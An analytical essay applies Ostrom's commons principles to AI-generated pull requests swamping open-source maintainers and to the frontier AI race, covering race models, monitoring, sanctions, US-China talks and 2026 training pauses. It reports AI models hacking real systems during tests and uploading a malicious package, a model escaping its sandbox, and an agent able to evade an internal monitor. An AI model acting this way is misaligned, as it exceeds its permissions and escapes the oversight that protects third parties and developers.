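Machine-written contributions take up volunteers' time rather than server capacity. Suppose a project accepts one in ten proposed changes, and an accepted change is worth an hour of the submitter's time. The expected benefit of submitting a change is then six minutes, so nobody will bother if it takes a day to write, but submitting is worthwhile if it takes only a five-minute prompt. A maintainer who needs half an hour to check each change then spends five hours for every one worth accepting.

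Andrew Lamb helps maintain DataFusion, an open-source program for querying data. In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (2026), he reports that the number of proposed changes awaiting review rose from about 300 in the summer to 500 by mid-October. One account submitted twelve changes in under three hours. The project now limits outsiders to three open proposals at a time and turns away AI agents that work without meaningful human oversight. It also makes contributors test changes on their own allowance of computing time, which cut the wait for tests from over seven hours on some days to minutes.

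Villagers would recognise these rules, which amount to a quota, a boundary and a matching of costs to benefits. The rules solved the problem with the testing computers, but the backlog of proposals was still growing in December. *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (2026) describes another loss. Lamb used to give newcomers priority because teaching them was an investment in the community, but now gives it to people who use the software.

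In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) searched 10,000 popular projects for proposals that maintainers had labelled as "slop", or low-quality AI output. The monthly number rose from 13 in September 2025 to 342 in May 2026, then levelled off. Only 76 projects had any, and two of those accounted for 42 percent of the total. The search missed bad proposals that maintainers closed without labelling them, so the true number must be higher. The 1,786 proposals came from 1,074 people, most of whom had submitted just one, and graduated sanctions do little against people who offend once and never return.

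Large projects were affected too. In a Linux Foundation survey of 234 contributors and maintainers, those running projects with more than 50 contributors estimated that almost a third of incoming changes were low-quality or AI-generated, compared with about a quarter overall. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* that burnout had become their main worry.

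Better models may relieve some of this. Bogus security reports overwhelmed curl, a widely used data transfer tool, in 2025. By April 2026 its lead developer said these had stopped and that very good reports, almost all written with AI's help, were arriving instead. *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* (Chiang, 2026) notes that curl had also stopped paying for reports, so better AI was not the only change. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, De Icaza (2026) estimates that 80 percent of the changes he receives involve AI, and finds that they are now roughly right. Maintainers still need time to check even good changes.

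Some projects have responded by refusing all outside changes. *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) describes several, including tldraw and Flue, that keep their code open but have their own AI agents do the work. Refusing outside changes does not stop an insider. Chiang points out that the attackers who hid a backdoor in the software xz published it from an account that the project already trusted.

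Websites face a similar choice over whether to block crawlers. Tori Noble argued on Techdirt in June 2026 that blocking them also harms journalists, researchers and the Internet Archive, which preserves old web pages. Measures against overuse can therefore lead to the enclosure that the founders of these commons wanted to prevent.

### Could AI's own inputs be a commons?

Some scholars want communities to govern the resources used to make AI. Garrido-Merchán divides these resources into five layers: data, computing power, models, shared knowledge such as benchmarks, and energy. Pairing each layer with each of Ostrom's eight principles gives a grid of 40 cells for recording what any institution does. A data cooperative, for example, would mostly fill cells in the data row.

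Some of the arrangements in the grid already exist. In 2022 the BigScience collaboration of more than 1,000 researchers released BLOOM, a large language model it had trained on a French public supercomputer. Europe and the United States have programmes that give researchers access to public computing power. Garrido-Merchán rates such programmes weak on collective choice, because the governments that pay for the machines set the rules. A company that publishes its model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, does not create a commons either if it alone decides what to release next.

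Much of the other work is still advice. *A Practical Framework for Applying Ostrom's Principles to Data Commons Governance* (Ruhaak, Bloom and colleagues, 2021) turns each principle into questions for people who want to pool data, such as who may use it and which disputes should go to court. It does not test whether groups that answer the questions do better. Its question for principle 7 is whether the users' rules comply with data protection law, which reverses Ostrom's question of whether the authorities respect the users' rules.

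BLOOM shows that a large international group can build a model together and share it. None of these projects has persuaded a leading AI company to use less data or computing power than it could afford. Computing power would be the most natural place to try setting limits, since chips are easy to count and withhold. But Garrido-Merchán observes that this also makes computing power the hardest layer to keep in common, because whoever owns the chips can easily exclude everyone else.

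## Is an AI race a commons dilemma?

Frontier AI developers, the few companies that train the most capable AI models, are racing to build better ones, and their governments are racing too. Each may want more time for safety work but fear that a rival would use the delay to get ahead. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) therefore treats responsible development as a possible collective action problem between companies. Whether Ostrom's design principles could help depends on how closely this problem resembles the ones solved by the farmers and fishers she studied.

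### Taking the race apart

Ostrom and her colleagues developed the Institutional Analysis and Development (IAD) framework for this kind of diagnosis. It starts with the resource, the community that uses it, and the rules people actually follow, which may differ from the written ones. These shape a situation in which actors hold positions, choose actions, have some information and some control over the outcome, and receive payoffs. If people dislike the outcome, they may change the rules. Garrido-Merchán calls the framework a diagnostic scaffold rather than a predictive theory, since it helps analysts decide which questions to ask but doesn't answer them.

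In the AI race, the actors are developers and governments. A government can hold several positions at once, as regulator, customer and competitor of other governments. A developer's actions include choosing how much computing power to put into a new model, how long to test it and when to release it. Information is incomplete, because rivals can try a released model but not one that a company uses only internally. Each developer controls only its own speed. The payoffs are the profits and influence that come with a lead, less the developer's own share of any harm.

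The framework sorts rules into seven types, according to which part of the situation they change.

| Type of rule | What it settles | In an older commons | A question for AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boundary | Who may take part | Törbel kept outsiders off its pasture | Who may train the largest models? |
| Position | Which roles exist | Valencia's farmers elected a syndic | Are there inspectors as well as developers? |
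| Choice | What people in each role may do | Villagers could graze only as many cows as they could feed in winter | How large may a training run be? |
| Information | Who must tell whom what | Alanya's fishers gave the mayor their list of sites | What must developers disclose about unreleased models? |
| Aggregation | How separate decisions combine | Some Swiss villages needed unanimity to change a rule | Can one developer go ahead without the others' consent? |
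| Scope | Which outcomes are acceptable | The fur seal treaty allowed a halt to killing if the herd fell too low | How much risk of an accident is acceptable? |
| Payoff | Who gains and who pays | Water thieves at Castellón paid a few pennies | Who pays for the damage a model causes? |

A theorist who calls the race a prisoner's dilemma treats all seven as fixed, but villagers often changed theirs. A government could change most of them for the companies on its territory. However, limiting its own companies may also help a rival country, so the government has to consider how each rule would affect a second race, the one between countries.

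### What is the shared resource?

The shared resource is much less obvious for AI developers than for fishers. One candidate is society's limited tolerance for accidents. Suppose a country will accept a 5 percent chance of a serious AI accident each year. Five developers who each run an independent 1 percent risk create a total risk of 4.9 percent, and a sixth raises it to 5.9 percent. Each developer's risk leaves less room for the others, and stopping anyone from taking risks is hard, so the tolerance is a common-pool resource.

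But the risks may not be independent. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025) models a technology that causes a catastrophe if anyone pushes it past an unknown threshold. The threshold is the same for everyone, so the danger depends only on how far the leading developer goes. Developers would then share a hazard, as Stern's users of risky technologies do, but not a stock that each of them draws down.

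Public trust is closer to a fishery, because an accident at one company can make people distrust all of them, and trust can recover if companies behave well for long enough. But wanting to keep that trust gives developers a reason to avoid only the harms that people would notice and blame on AI. A company with a good record might also win customers after a rival's scandal.

Another candidate for the shared resource is the time available to make AI systems safe. Suppose safety researchers need four years, one developer will reach a dangerous level of capability in five, and another will reach it in three. Everyone gets three years, and the slower developer can't lengthen that by slowing down. If the faster one waits a year, every safety researcher benefits equally from the extra time, and none of them uses it up. Extra time is therefore a public good, and the fastest developer decides how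 much of it there is.

Safety knowledge is also a public good once published, and so invites free riding, but a company that keeps it secret turns it into a toll good. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) points out that some safety work also makes AI more capable. A developer that shares its findings may therefore help a rival catch up, a risk a farmer hardly faces when teaching a neighbour to mend a canal bank.

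Kouper, Jolley and colleagues (2025) note in *Collective Action and Public Participation in AI* that AI can be a private, club or public good, depending on the context. The lead in the AI race is more clearly a private good, since only one developer can hold it at a time.

### When restraint helps a rival

A fisher who holds back leaves fish for everyone, including himself. Others may catch most of them, but he can usually return next season on the same terms. An AI developer that holds back makes everyone a little safer but may hand a rival the lead, and if that lead is decisive, the developer may not get another chance to compete. In Polborn's model, restraint is a public good but also lowers the careful player's chance of winning.

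An invented example shows how much the answer depends on the size of the disaster. Two developers compete for a prize worth 100, and each can go slow or fast. The chance of a disaster is 0.1 if both go slow, 0.3 if one goes fast and 0.4 if both do. If a disaster happens, the prize is destroyed and each developer also loses an amount *c*. If there is no disaster, developers going at the same speed are equally likely to win, and a fast one beats a slow one nine times in ten.

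A developer that goes fast against a slow rival has a 70 percent chance of avoiding disaster and, if it does, a 90 percent chance of winning, so its expected payoff is 0.7 × 0.9 × 100 − 0.3*c*, or 63 − 0.3*c*. The table gives each developer's expected payoff in all four cases.

| | Rival goes slow | Rival goes fast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Go slow** | 45 − 0.1*c* | 7 − 0.3*c* |
| **Go fast** | 63 − 0.3*c* | 30 − 0.4*c* |

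Against a slow rival, going fast gains 18 but adds 0.2*c* to the expected loss, so it is the better choice only if *c* is below 90. Against a fast rival, going fast gains 23 and adds 0.1*c*, so it is better if *c* is below 230.

If *c* is below 90, each developer does better by going fast whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if both went slow, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is between 90 and 230, each prefers to go slow if the other does and fast if the other does, so, like Runge's villagers, they need only assurance that the other will go slow. If *c* is above 230, each does better by going slow whatever its rival does.

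How much assurance developers need depends heavily on *c*. If *c* is 100, a developer should go slow only if it is at least 87 percent sure that its rival will. That threshold falls to 40 percent if *c* is 150 and 12 percent if *c* is 200.

The developers may also disagree about the danger. A developer that thinks every chance of disaster is half as large will go fast against a slow rival unless *c* is above 290, instead of 90. If *c* is 50 for one developer and 150 for the other, the first goes fast whatever its rival does. The second would have gone slow against a slow rival, but now goes fast too. Polborn gets a similar result, in which the most reckless player alone determines how much restraint is possible.

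The comforting case, with *c* above 230, exists only because a second fast developer adds to the danger. If the chance of disaster were 0.3 with either one or two fast developers, a developer facing a fast rival could not reduce it by slowing down, so it would go fast however large *c* was. In Polborn's model too, maximum recklessness by everyone is always an equilibrium. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which no catastrophe, however large, deters the players. A frightening enough danger gives the players more reason to agree on restraint, but does not guarantee it.

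Making victory less decisive helps more reliably. If a fast developer beat a slow one only six times in ten, its expected payoff would fall from 63 to 42, below the 45 it would get by going slow. Both developers could then safely go slow even if *c* were zero. An agreement to share the prize would have a similar effect, much as the fur seal treaty removed the reason to hunt at sea by sharing out the skins.

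### What the race models disagree about

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is the best-known model of an AI race. Each team has a skill level between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the teams' "enmity". If there is a disaster, every team gets 0.

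If no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, each chooses a safety level of *s* = *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1, which is full safety. Here *e* is enmity and *n* is the number of teams. When *μ* = 1 and enmity is at its maximum of 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five, because each of the five is less likely to win and so has less to lose by making its own AI more dangerous. With two teams and *μ* still at 1, both choose full safety if enmity falls to 0.5.

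Enmity, *e*, corresponds to *c* in the invented example. If winning is worth 100 more than losing, then *c* = 100(1 − *e*)/*e*. At an enmity of 1, losing is as bad as a disaster, so *c* is zero. At 0.5, *c* is 100, just enough to turn the prisoner's dilemma into a game of trust. Too much fear of one another can therefore trap developers, as can too little fear of a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that when two teams with an enmity of 1 know each other's skill, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent, since teams that discover they are close cut more corners. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* qualifies this result, because information can also show rivals that they are far apart, in which case they compete less.

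The case for openness is stronger in two later models because their firms can respond to each other over time. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms keep adjusting their speed while safety improves at a fixed rate, and disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's technology gets ahead of safety. As in the invented example, the firms race when risk is low and pace when it is high, and either can be an equilibrium when risk is intermediate. Pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their latest models, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

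In the other model, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms that stop cannot restart. If monitoring is slow enough, both may race until disaster strikes, because neither can count on the other to notice and follow if it stops. Somewhat faster monitoring can also do harm when trust is limited, because it tempts each firm to wait for the other to stop first. Very fast monitoring removes this problem. Openness about who is ahead may therefore intensify a race, but openness about who is keeping an agreement usually helps, as it did on the canals.

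The main uncertainty is which game AI developers are playing. Fudenberg and Koh quote the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who both said in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if their competitors paused too. That fits a game of trust, but developers in a prisoner's dilemma could easily say the same. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that supporters of racing, who see a prisoner's dilemma, overestimate the gains from winning and underestimate the risks, including the risk of provoking rivals to race. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) that self-interest could even lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. These disputes are mostly about the sizes of the payoffs, which nobody has measured.

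### Would the users organise?

Even users who would gain from an agreement may not manage to make one. In *A General Framework for Analyzing Sustainability of Social-Ecological Systems*, Ostrom (2009) updated the SES framework, a checklist she first published in 2007. She picked out ten variables that often affect whether users organise. The last column applies them roughly to frontier AI.

| Variable | What favours self-organisation | Frontier AI |
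| --- | --- | --- |
| Size of the resource | Moderate size | Unfavourable: an accident could affect the whole world |
| Productivity | Users can see some scarcity, but the resource is not exhausted | Unclear: a disaster might come with little warning |
| Predictability | Users can estimate what a rule would do | Unfavourable: the benefit of slowing down is very uncertain |
| Mobility | The resource stays put | Mixed: software and staff move easily, large data centres do not |
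| Number of users | Usually few | Favourable: a few companies lead |
| Leadership | Respected, enterprising users | Mixed: the likely leaders are also rivals |
| Shared norms | Users trust one another to keep agreements | Mixed: researchers share a profession, but rival states share much less |
| Shared knowledge | Users agree on how the resource works | Unfavourable: experts disagree about the danger |
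| Importance | Users depend on the resource or value it highly | Mixed: safety matters to developers, but so does winning |
| Freedom to make rules | Users can make and enforce their own | Mixed: states can, but antitrust law may stop companies |

Adding up the rows would be misleading because, as Ostrom stresses, the effect of each variable depends on the others. The number of users is an example. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that having few firms makes the industry easier for the law to follow, and few firms can also meet more easily. But Polborn finds that two rivals can be the most dangerous number, because with more of them a small advantage is less likely to decide the winner. Armstrong and colleagues usually find that more rivals increase the danger. In their model only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, while in Polborn's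 any rival's can, so the better number of firms depends partly on whose AI could cause a disaster.

### Attempts to apply Ostrom to AI

Most published attempts to apply Ostrom's work to AI deal with something other than the race. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré 2025) is mainly about organisations that use AI. It treats the design principles as "alignment operators", rules that change a game so that cooperating is in each player's interest, and illustrates graduated sanctions with a prisoner's dilemma. Two players who cooperate get one year in jail each. A player who defects against a cooperator goes free the first time, but each past defection adds to the penalty. If each one adds 0.4 years, a selfish player defects three times and then stops, because the fourth penalty would be 1.2 years, more than the one year for cooperating. In a race for a decisive lead, even three defections could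 be too many. The example also assumes that someone can impose the penalty.

One of Harré's real cases is ICANN, the body that coordinates internet domain names. It has defined membership groups, open meetings and several layers of organisation. But its members also have a strong common interest in coordinating, because everyone online benefits if each name leads to only one place. In a 2021 summary of a review with Seth Baum, Robert de Neufville separates such coordination problems from competitive races, where individual and collective interests diverge. Because ICANN's problem is one of coordination, its success is weak evidence about races.

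LaCroix and Mohseni (2020), in *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, simulated 100 AI researchers who decide whether to follow ethical guidelines at some sacrifice to themselves. If too few in a group follow them, everyone in it may lose. Cooperation did best when groups were small, the sacrifice was low and the perceived risk of failure was high. This fits much of the evidence from villages, but the model has no prize for getting ahead. LaCroix and Mohseni doubt that conclusions about other dilemmas, such as climate change, apply fully to AI.

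Others apply Ostrom's conclusions more loosely. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) cites her work on water and fisheries to support governing AI through networks of public and private bodies. The analogy is reasonable for agreeing on technical standards, but it doesn't show that such networks could slow a race. De Neufville and Baum (2021), in *Collective action on artificial intelligence*, judged that the literature on AI and collective action was generally poorly grounded in social science.

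Calling AI safety a shared responsibility can also obscure who is creating the danger. Kayla Blomquist and colleagues warn that broad cooperation on safety must not reduce the accountability of the leading developers and states. Most of the people an AI disaster would harm have no part in building the technology, and Ostrom's 1990 study excluded cases of major harm to outsiders.

This matters even if the developers cooperate perfectly. In the invented example with *c* at 150, two developers who both go slow can expect 30 each, so they would be happy with their agreement. But there is still a 10 percent chance of disaster. If everyone else would lose 10,000 in a disaster, their expected loss under the agreement is 1,000, which they might refuse to accept if they had a vote.

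## Do the conditions for self-government hold among AI firms and states?

Some of the developers' mistakes have already harmed outsiders. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into other companies' computer systems, including those of Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. By the end of September, six leading American companies had signed a safety accord at the White House, the United States and China had agreed to warn each other about AI incidents, and OpenAI had twice paused some of its training. Most of these steps are voluntary and only a few months old, but they can be compared with Ostrom's principles.

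The scores in the table are judgements as of early December 2026. The companies and the two leading countries have separate columns because only the companies have a government above them.

| Principle | Among leading American developers | Between the United States and China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Clear boundaries | Partly: the leaders are few, but others soon catch up with their older models | Partly: chips are easier to control than software |
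| 2. Rules that fit | Partly: safeguards rise with capability, but whoever slows down bears the cost | Absent: there are no shared limits |
| 3. Users make the rules | Partly: each company writes its own, and joint rules are thin | Partly: both can negotiate but have agreed on little |
| 4. Accountable monitors | Partly: companies report on themselves and admit some outsiders | Absent |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | Partly: governments can impose fines, but the companies cannot | Absent |
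| 6. Cheap conflict resolution | Absent for disputes about safety | Partly: a dialogue and an incident channel |
| 7. Right to organise | Partly: Washington favours self-policing, within limits | Met |
| 8. Nested layers | Partly: several governments regulate, without much coordination | Absent: there is no layer above the two governments |

### Who is inside the boundary?

About half a dozen companies lead the field. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks the American ones are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Newcomers need billions of dollars' worth of chips, so the leaders know who their rivals are.

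Stopping older capabilities from spreading is much harder. Some developers, many of them Chinese, publish their models' weights, and anyone who downloads these can run the model and remove its safeguards. The best open models are some months behind the best closed ones. If the lag is nine months, an ability that six companies control in January will be available by October to anyone with enough computers. An agreement among the leaders could therefore delay the misuse of a dangerous ability but not prevent it. This matters less for the race itself, since running last year's model doesn't put anyone in the lead.

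Since 2022, the United States has tried to draw a second boundary by restricting sales of its best AI chips to China, but Chinese developers could still rent the chips in data centres abroad. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a November 2026 rule requires licences when such data centres supply Chinese companies with significant computing power.

Unlike Törbel's ban on outsiders, the chip controls exclude a country, China, whose restraint is essential. The controls may lengthen the American lead, which would give American companies more room to slow down, but they also give China a grievance. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the dispute over chips was still unresolved after the two presidents met in November. Washington could instead offer China access to chips in exchange for restraint, as sealskins were offered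 in 1911, but it would have to relax the controls to do so.

### Who writes the rules?

Each leading developer has a safety framework, which names dangerous abilities and the safeguards a model with those abilities needs. OpenAI's has a "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave reasons for slowing down, including preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach this threshold. Such rules fit local conditions, as principle 2 requires, because they demand stronger safeguards for more dangerous models. But each company writes and interprets its own rules, and can change them.

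The developers have made few rules together. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about threats, worrying capabilities and weaknesses in their models.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed in September 2026, signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia. It recommends internal controls on dangerous capabilities, a dedicated team to run them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*). The companies already had several of these measures in place. Their representatives will also meet regularly to agree on standards, which is the closest the industry has come to Törbel's yearly assembly. But the signatories declared each company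 responsible for its own technology, and none of the four recommendations limits how fast a company may develop AI.

Competition law may discourage AI firms from agreeing on more, because a joint pause could look like a cartel. Sharing safety tests is much easier to defend. A one-page accord does not exempt firms from competition law, but the government could remove the doubt by granting an exemption, as it did for chip makers in 1987.

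Nobody compensates a company for the customers it may lose by slowing down. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises a post in which OpenAI acknowledges this risk and calls for shared thresholds at which a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before going further. OpenAI has not yet specified the first threshold or how to pass it.

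One measure it suggests is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. This makes companies easy to compare. However, rewarding a model for successful hacks can make it much better at hacking, and may hardly change how well it predicts ordinary text. A limit on perplexity alone could therefore fail as the blue whale unit did, by measuring the wrong thing. OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other tests.

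The people most exposed to the risk have little say. Neither Hugging Face nor any Chinese developer signed the accord. The African Union has called for global AI governance to reflect the views of poorer countries (Turbov, 2026, *Beyond the AI arms race*), but a country with no leading developer has little it can withhold if others ignore it.

### What can outsiders check?

Much of what the public knows about AI incidents comes from the companies that caused them. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during tests of their hacking skills. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that the models were told the test was a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that the systems were real, and one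 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged this behaviour misaligned, though it found no attempt to conceal it.

Reports like this are useful but a poor basis for comparing companies. Suppose one company has 10 incidents and finds 8, while another has 20 and finds 4. If both report everything they find, the more careful company looks twice as dangerous. Punishing companies for the incidents they report could therefore lead them to stop looking.

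Outside evaluators can find what a company has missed. Two researchers, from the evaluation group METR and from Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents. METR reported in October 2026 that an agent could have avoided monitoring in several ways. When the testing began, OpenAI was also not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. It now monitors all such runs for its most capable models.

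*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that the law require every frontier developer to accept embedded evaluators with roughly the same access as employees. Anthropic has already begun working with some. Evaluators who depend on a company's invitation are in a weak position because the company can decline to renew it. Valencia's guards answered to a syndic elected by the farmers, and only a regulator or the developers jointly could give AI evaluators similar independence. Warnings also have to reach someone who will act on them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) mentions a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

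Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has let the European Commission demand access to general-purpose models and evaluate them itself. In October, the EU's AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks, but lawyers dispute how far the law reaches, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Some argue that an exemption for research covers the kind of testing in which the hacks happened. If they are right, regulators can inspect a model once it is on sale but may have no power over that testing.

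States hardly monitor each other's AI development. Large data centres are easy to find because they use so much electricity, and inspectors could count the chips inside, but it is harder to know what the chips are doing. Suppose two countries agree that no training run may use more than 10²⁶ calculations. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, would reach that limit in 29 days. An inspector who came twice a year and only counted chips could not tell whether the chips had spent a month training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

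Valencian farmers could monitor each other by looking at an irrigation gate, but an inspector would need records from an AI company's chips or access to its software to find out what the chips are computing. The London research institute Chatham House argues that China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights and training processes, so enforceable agreements are politically untenable for now. Researchers have proposed ways to check what chips are computing without revealing the model, but no treaty uses them yet.

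### What does it cost to break a rule?

The EU has the heaviest fines. A developer that breaks the EU's rules for general-purpose models can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies in early December and could open formal investigations that month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

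Even the largest fine may be small compared with what a company could gain by breaking the rules. A developer with €40 billion in yearly sales would owe at most €1.2 billion. Basu cites reports that OpenAI was seeking funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. If breaking a rule raised the value of such a company by 1 percent, its owners would gain $14 billion, roughly ten times the fine. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market, which could cost the developer far more. But a restriction would also hurt European businesses that rely on the model, which makes the threat less credible than a fine.

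American states impose smaller penalties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These penalties are graduated, as principle 5 recommends, but even $3 million is trivial for a company worth a trillion dollars.

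The developers have no formal way to punish one another. President Trump called the White House accord "morally binding", and a company that ignored it would mainly risk its reputation. The United States can withhold chips from China, but it already does so whatever China does about safety, so the restriction gives China no reason to cooperate.

### Settling disputes between Washington and Beijing

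After a September 2026 summit in Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the agreement leaves open which incidents are serious enough to report. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) confirmed both arrangements from the Chinese side. The two governments also agreed to improve crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

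The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If a Chinese company's agent escaped from a test and broke into an American power company, a quick warning might persuade Washington that it was not under attack. But EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that in mid-November nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need to make a habit of talking before they face an emergency.

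Valencia's water court could rule that a farmer had taken water out of turn. The incident channel cannot make such rulings, and the two countries have no shared rules to apply. Their leaders still disagree on whether they want any. In Shenzhen in November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that the two had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. But Voice of America reported that month that no written statement from the talks contained the agreement.

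American developers can sue each other, but courts enforce laws and contracts, and the White House accord is neither. If one signatory thinks another has skipped its audit, it can complain at the next meeting or in the press.

### Permission and layers

Trump has praised AI companies' "tremendous self-policing", but the American government objected when one company's rules restricted the government itself. Anthropic had sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026 by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in November that the ruling still stood, although a court in California had found a parallel designation unconstitutional. Principle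 7 is therefore only partly met, because a company may suffer for making a safety rule that its largest customer dislikes.

Several layers of government regulate AI, but they often work against one another. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, which states had passed partly because Congress had not acted. Meta declined to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose models. China requires companies to pass a security assessment before offering many public chatbots. In November 2026 ifeng reported that the country's economic planning agency would speed up AI legislation.

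Overlapping rules can still be useful. If a dangerous model has to pass three independent checks and each catches 70 percent of such models, fewer than 3 percent get through (0.3³ = 0.027). But if three regulators all rely on the company's own test results, they are effectively making one check. A model that a developer uses only internally, in a country without such rules, might face no outside check.

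### Does restraint bring more restraint?

If AI developers are conditional cooperators, a developer that visibly slows down should make its rivals more willing to slow down too. The pauses of 2026 provide a rough test of this.

OpenAI acted first. In August it paused some of its frontier training for two weeks and moved resources to safety, after an unreleased model escaped the closed environment, or sandbox, meant to contain it (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival companies. Siddiqui (2026) says in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that agreement could be difficult.

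On 20 September OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, this time because a research model had gained limited internet access. It resumed on 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the safeguards it has introduced, including a ban on live internet access during frontier training. Shortly before resuming, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

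No other leading developer appears to have matched either pause. Then, in an essay on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. He said no incident had prompted the delay and the company wanted time to improve security and alignment. Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei had called for a slowdown in an earlier essay, in September. Anthropic will also wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using each new frontier model to develop more capable ones.

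Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race this close, but the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagrees. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 5 to 7 percent of its nominal length, although the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. The estimate is low because research continues during the delay, so the company will have better methods when pretraining starts. If the estimate is right, Anthropic also loses much less of its lead than six weeks would suggest, so the delay is weaker evidence that the company is willing to make sacrifices.

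The 14-day wait may matter more. Lifland expects that if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei suggests that the law require 60 to 90 days. If that wait applied to every small improvement from January 2027, it would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five. These estimated delays are all medians of very wide ranges. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, points out that Anthropic also made other sacrifices, such as moving researchers from capabilities to safety work.

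None of this shows conditional cooperation. OpenAI had its own urgent problems to fix, and it resumed training with new safeguards, apparently without regard to what its rivals had done. Anthropic began its delay in November but announced it only at the end of the month, so nobody could have matched it at the start. By 1 December OpenAI had proposed its shared thresholds, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists it among those who want to pace development. It is encouraging that both companies now publicly prefer a shared slowdown, but OpenAI gives up nothing under its proposal until others accept.

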